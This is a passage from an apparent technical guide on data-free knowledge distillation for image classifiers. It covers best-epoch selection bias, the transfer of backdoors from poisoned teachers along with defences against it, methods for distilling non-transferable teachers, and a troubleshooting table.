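Mukherjee and colleagues call picking the best epoch standard practice and cite five earlier papers, including those by Nayak and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. This practice can raise a student's reported accuracy by as much as the difference between two methods. Suppose the accuracy settles at 90% and then varies randomly from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of 100 such epochs will show about 91.25%. The increase is larger for methods whose accuracy varies more between epochs.

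The pixel statistics matter much less. They are only six numbers for colour images, and owners usually publish them because users need them to run the network properly. Pretraining the student on real photographs is the most serious problem, since it supplies most of the visual features that distillation is supposed to transfer.

On CIFAR-100, the text-only encoder that He and colleagues tried matched their usual encoder only after they subtracted the average class-description vector from each description's vector. Without that step, the text-only encoder gave 68.53% and the usual one 69.79%, so pictures may have supplied some useful structure that centring can replace.

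Someone with a few labelled photographs should use some to choose settings and keep the rest for one final test. With 500 test photographs, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

### Teachers with a backdoor

Accuracy on ordinary photographs can't reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a network. A backdoored teacher classifies normal images correctly but assigns any image containing a trigger pattern to a class of the attacker's choice. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained ten such teachers on CIFAR-10, each with a different trigger in 10% of its training images, and distilled them with several methods. The table gives accuracy on clean images, followed by the share of triggered images assigned to the attacker's class.

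| Network | Grid in a corner | Small square | Watermark | Faint pattern over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.1%, 99.9% | 93.4%, 98.7% | 93.8%, 100% | 90.5%, 97.3% |
| Student, Micaelli and Storkey's method | 71.9%, 96.9% | 80.9%, 96.8% | 82.7%, 93.9% | 77.9%, 0.0% |
| Student, same method with a defence | 68.3%, 0.7% | 71.7%, 33.3% | 78.2%, 22.5% | 72.2%, 0.0% |
| Student, clean real images | 74.6%, 4.3% | 72.9%, 1.7% | 77.5%, 11.1% | 77.4%, 0.0% |

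Depending on the method, three to eight of the ten backdoors transferred to the student with a success rate above 90%. None did when the student learned from 10,000 clean real images. Triggers spread over the whole image mostly failed to transfer.

A search for images on which the teacher and student disagree can find a backdoor's trigger by itself, because the new student has no backdoor and so disagrees strongly with the teacher on images containing something like the trigger. However, backdoors also passed to students trained on unoptimised, trigger-free patches of a single photograph, so the teacher's soft outputs must carry some of the backdoor too. Better-looking images gave no protection. With CMI, the watermark backdoor worked on 99.0% of triggered images.

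The defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD, has two parts. The first shuffles the channels in the teacher's last few layers and penalises synthetic images whose predicted class stays the same. Recognising a normal image depends on many channels, so shuffling usually changes the predicted class, but a trigger relies on a few strong channels, so its predicted class often doesn't change. The second part, used later in training, searches for one small change that alters the student's outputs on most images, then trains the student to keep its outputs the same when that change is present.

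The parts work best on different triggers. In one set of runs, shuffling alone cut the grid trigger's success rate from 87.8% to 0.3%, but the watermark trigger's only from 93.9% to 57.0%. Using both parts lowered the watermark trigger's rate to 22.5%, which is still a considerable risk.

The defence also lowers clean accuracy. Hong, Zeng and colleagues write that CMI lost the least, but with the watermark it lost 9.3 points, while Micaelli and Storkey's method lost only 4.5. They also check clean accuracy when deciding whether to apply the second part of the defence, which is another use of real data in a data-free method.

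### Teachers trained to resist transfer

Some owners deliberately make a network hard to copy. In non-transferable learning, the teacher learns to classify its own kind of image correctly while treating a second kind as differently as possible. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}} - \min(1,\; \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}})$$

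where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the teacher's own images. The other two terms measure how far apart the two kinds of image are in the teacher's outputs and in its features. The second kind usually ends up in a single class.

The stored statistics then give the search the wrong target, because they describe a mixture of the teacher's own images and the others. Suppose a channel has a mean of 1 on the teacher's own images and 3 on the others, with a variance of 0.5 on each. After equal exposure to both, the layer stores a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.5. A set of images that perfectly matched the teacher's own would get a DeepInversion penalty of |1 − 2| + |0.5 − 1.5| = 2 for this channel. Rewarding disagreement between student and teacher makes this worse, because an ordinary student disagrees with the teacher most on the other images.

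Hong, Chen and colleagues found that dropping the statistics penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because the images become too poor. Their method, ATEsc, uses a side effect of the teacher's training, which leaves images of the second kind far from every class boundary. Small adversarial changes therefore rarely alter the class of these images, but easily alter the class of the teacher's own kind of image. ATEsc attacks every synthetic image and trains the student only on those whose class changes. The full version also pushes the student's outputs away from the teacher's on the rest.

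The next table shows the effect on NAYER. Teachers trained on house numbers transferred poorly to CIFAR-10 photographs, and teachers trained on CIFAR-10 transferred poorly to digits.

| Task and networks | Teacher | NAYER | Fragile images only | Full ATEsc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, VGG-13 to VGG-11 | 93.4% | 6.4% | 91.2% | 89.2% |
| House numbers, ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 93.0% | 54.8% | 88.1% | 85.9% |
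| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 to VGG-11 | 92.9% | 10.6% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 91.1% | 49.4% | 61.2% | 59.0% |

Keeping only fragile images gives the best accuracy here, but it can leave a backdoor in the student. Hong, Chen and colleagues also built backdoors by using triggered images as the second kind. With one trigger, training CMI's student only on fragile images raised its accuracy on normal images from 10.0% to 76.3%, but the backdoor still worked 96.5% of the time. Full ATEsc reduced the backdoor's success rate to 3.6%, with 68.5% accuracy on normal images. The 2023 defence struggled against backdoors of this type.

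ATEsc would probably make good synthetic images look suspicious if a legitimate teacher had been trained to withstand adversarial changes. The test therefore makes sense only for a teacher that is normally easy to fool with such changes.

### Common problems and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The rebuilt teacher misclassifies ordinary photographs | Wrong architecture, class order or pixel scaling | Correct these before making any images |
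| The teacher is certain, but other networks don't recognise the images | The class loss dominates, or the statistics come from the wrong point in a layer | Check where the measurement happens, then raise the weight of the statistics penalty |
| Images are smooth and blurred | Too much weight on smoothness | Lower that weight |
| Images of a class are nearly identical | Mode collapse | Add a contrastive loss, or restart the generator for each batch |
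| Some classes hardly appear | The generator favours easy classes | Set equal numbers of targets, or add an entropy loss |
| The student matches the teacher on synthetic images but fails on real ones | Poor coverage, or reliance on backgrounds | Add varied images or related photographs; match the networks' evidence maps |
| A method works with a ResNet teacher but not with a transformer | No stored statistics | Use UniDFKD, or ask the owner for saved statistics |
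| Black-box gradient estimates are zero | The service rounds its scores or returns only labels | Switch to a label-only method |
| The student stays near chance, and the images mix in unrelated content | A teacher trained to resist transfer | Keep only fragile images, then test for backdoors |
| Normal accuracy is good, but a small pattern sends many images to one class | A backdoor in the teacher | Distil on clean real images if possible; otherwise use a backdoor defence |
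| Accuracy drops on new photographs | Settings or epoch chosen on the test set | Choose them on separate images and test once |
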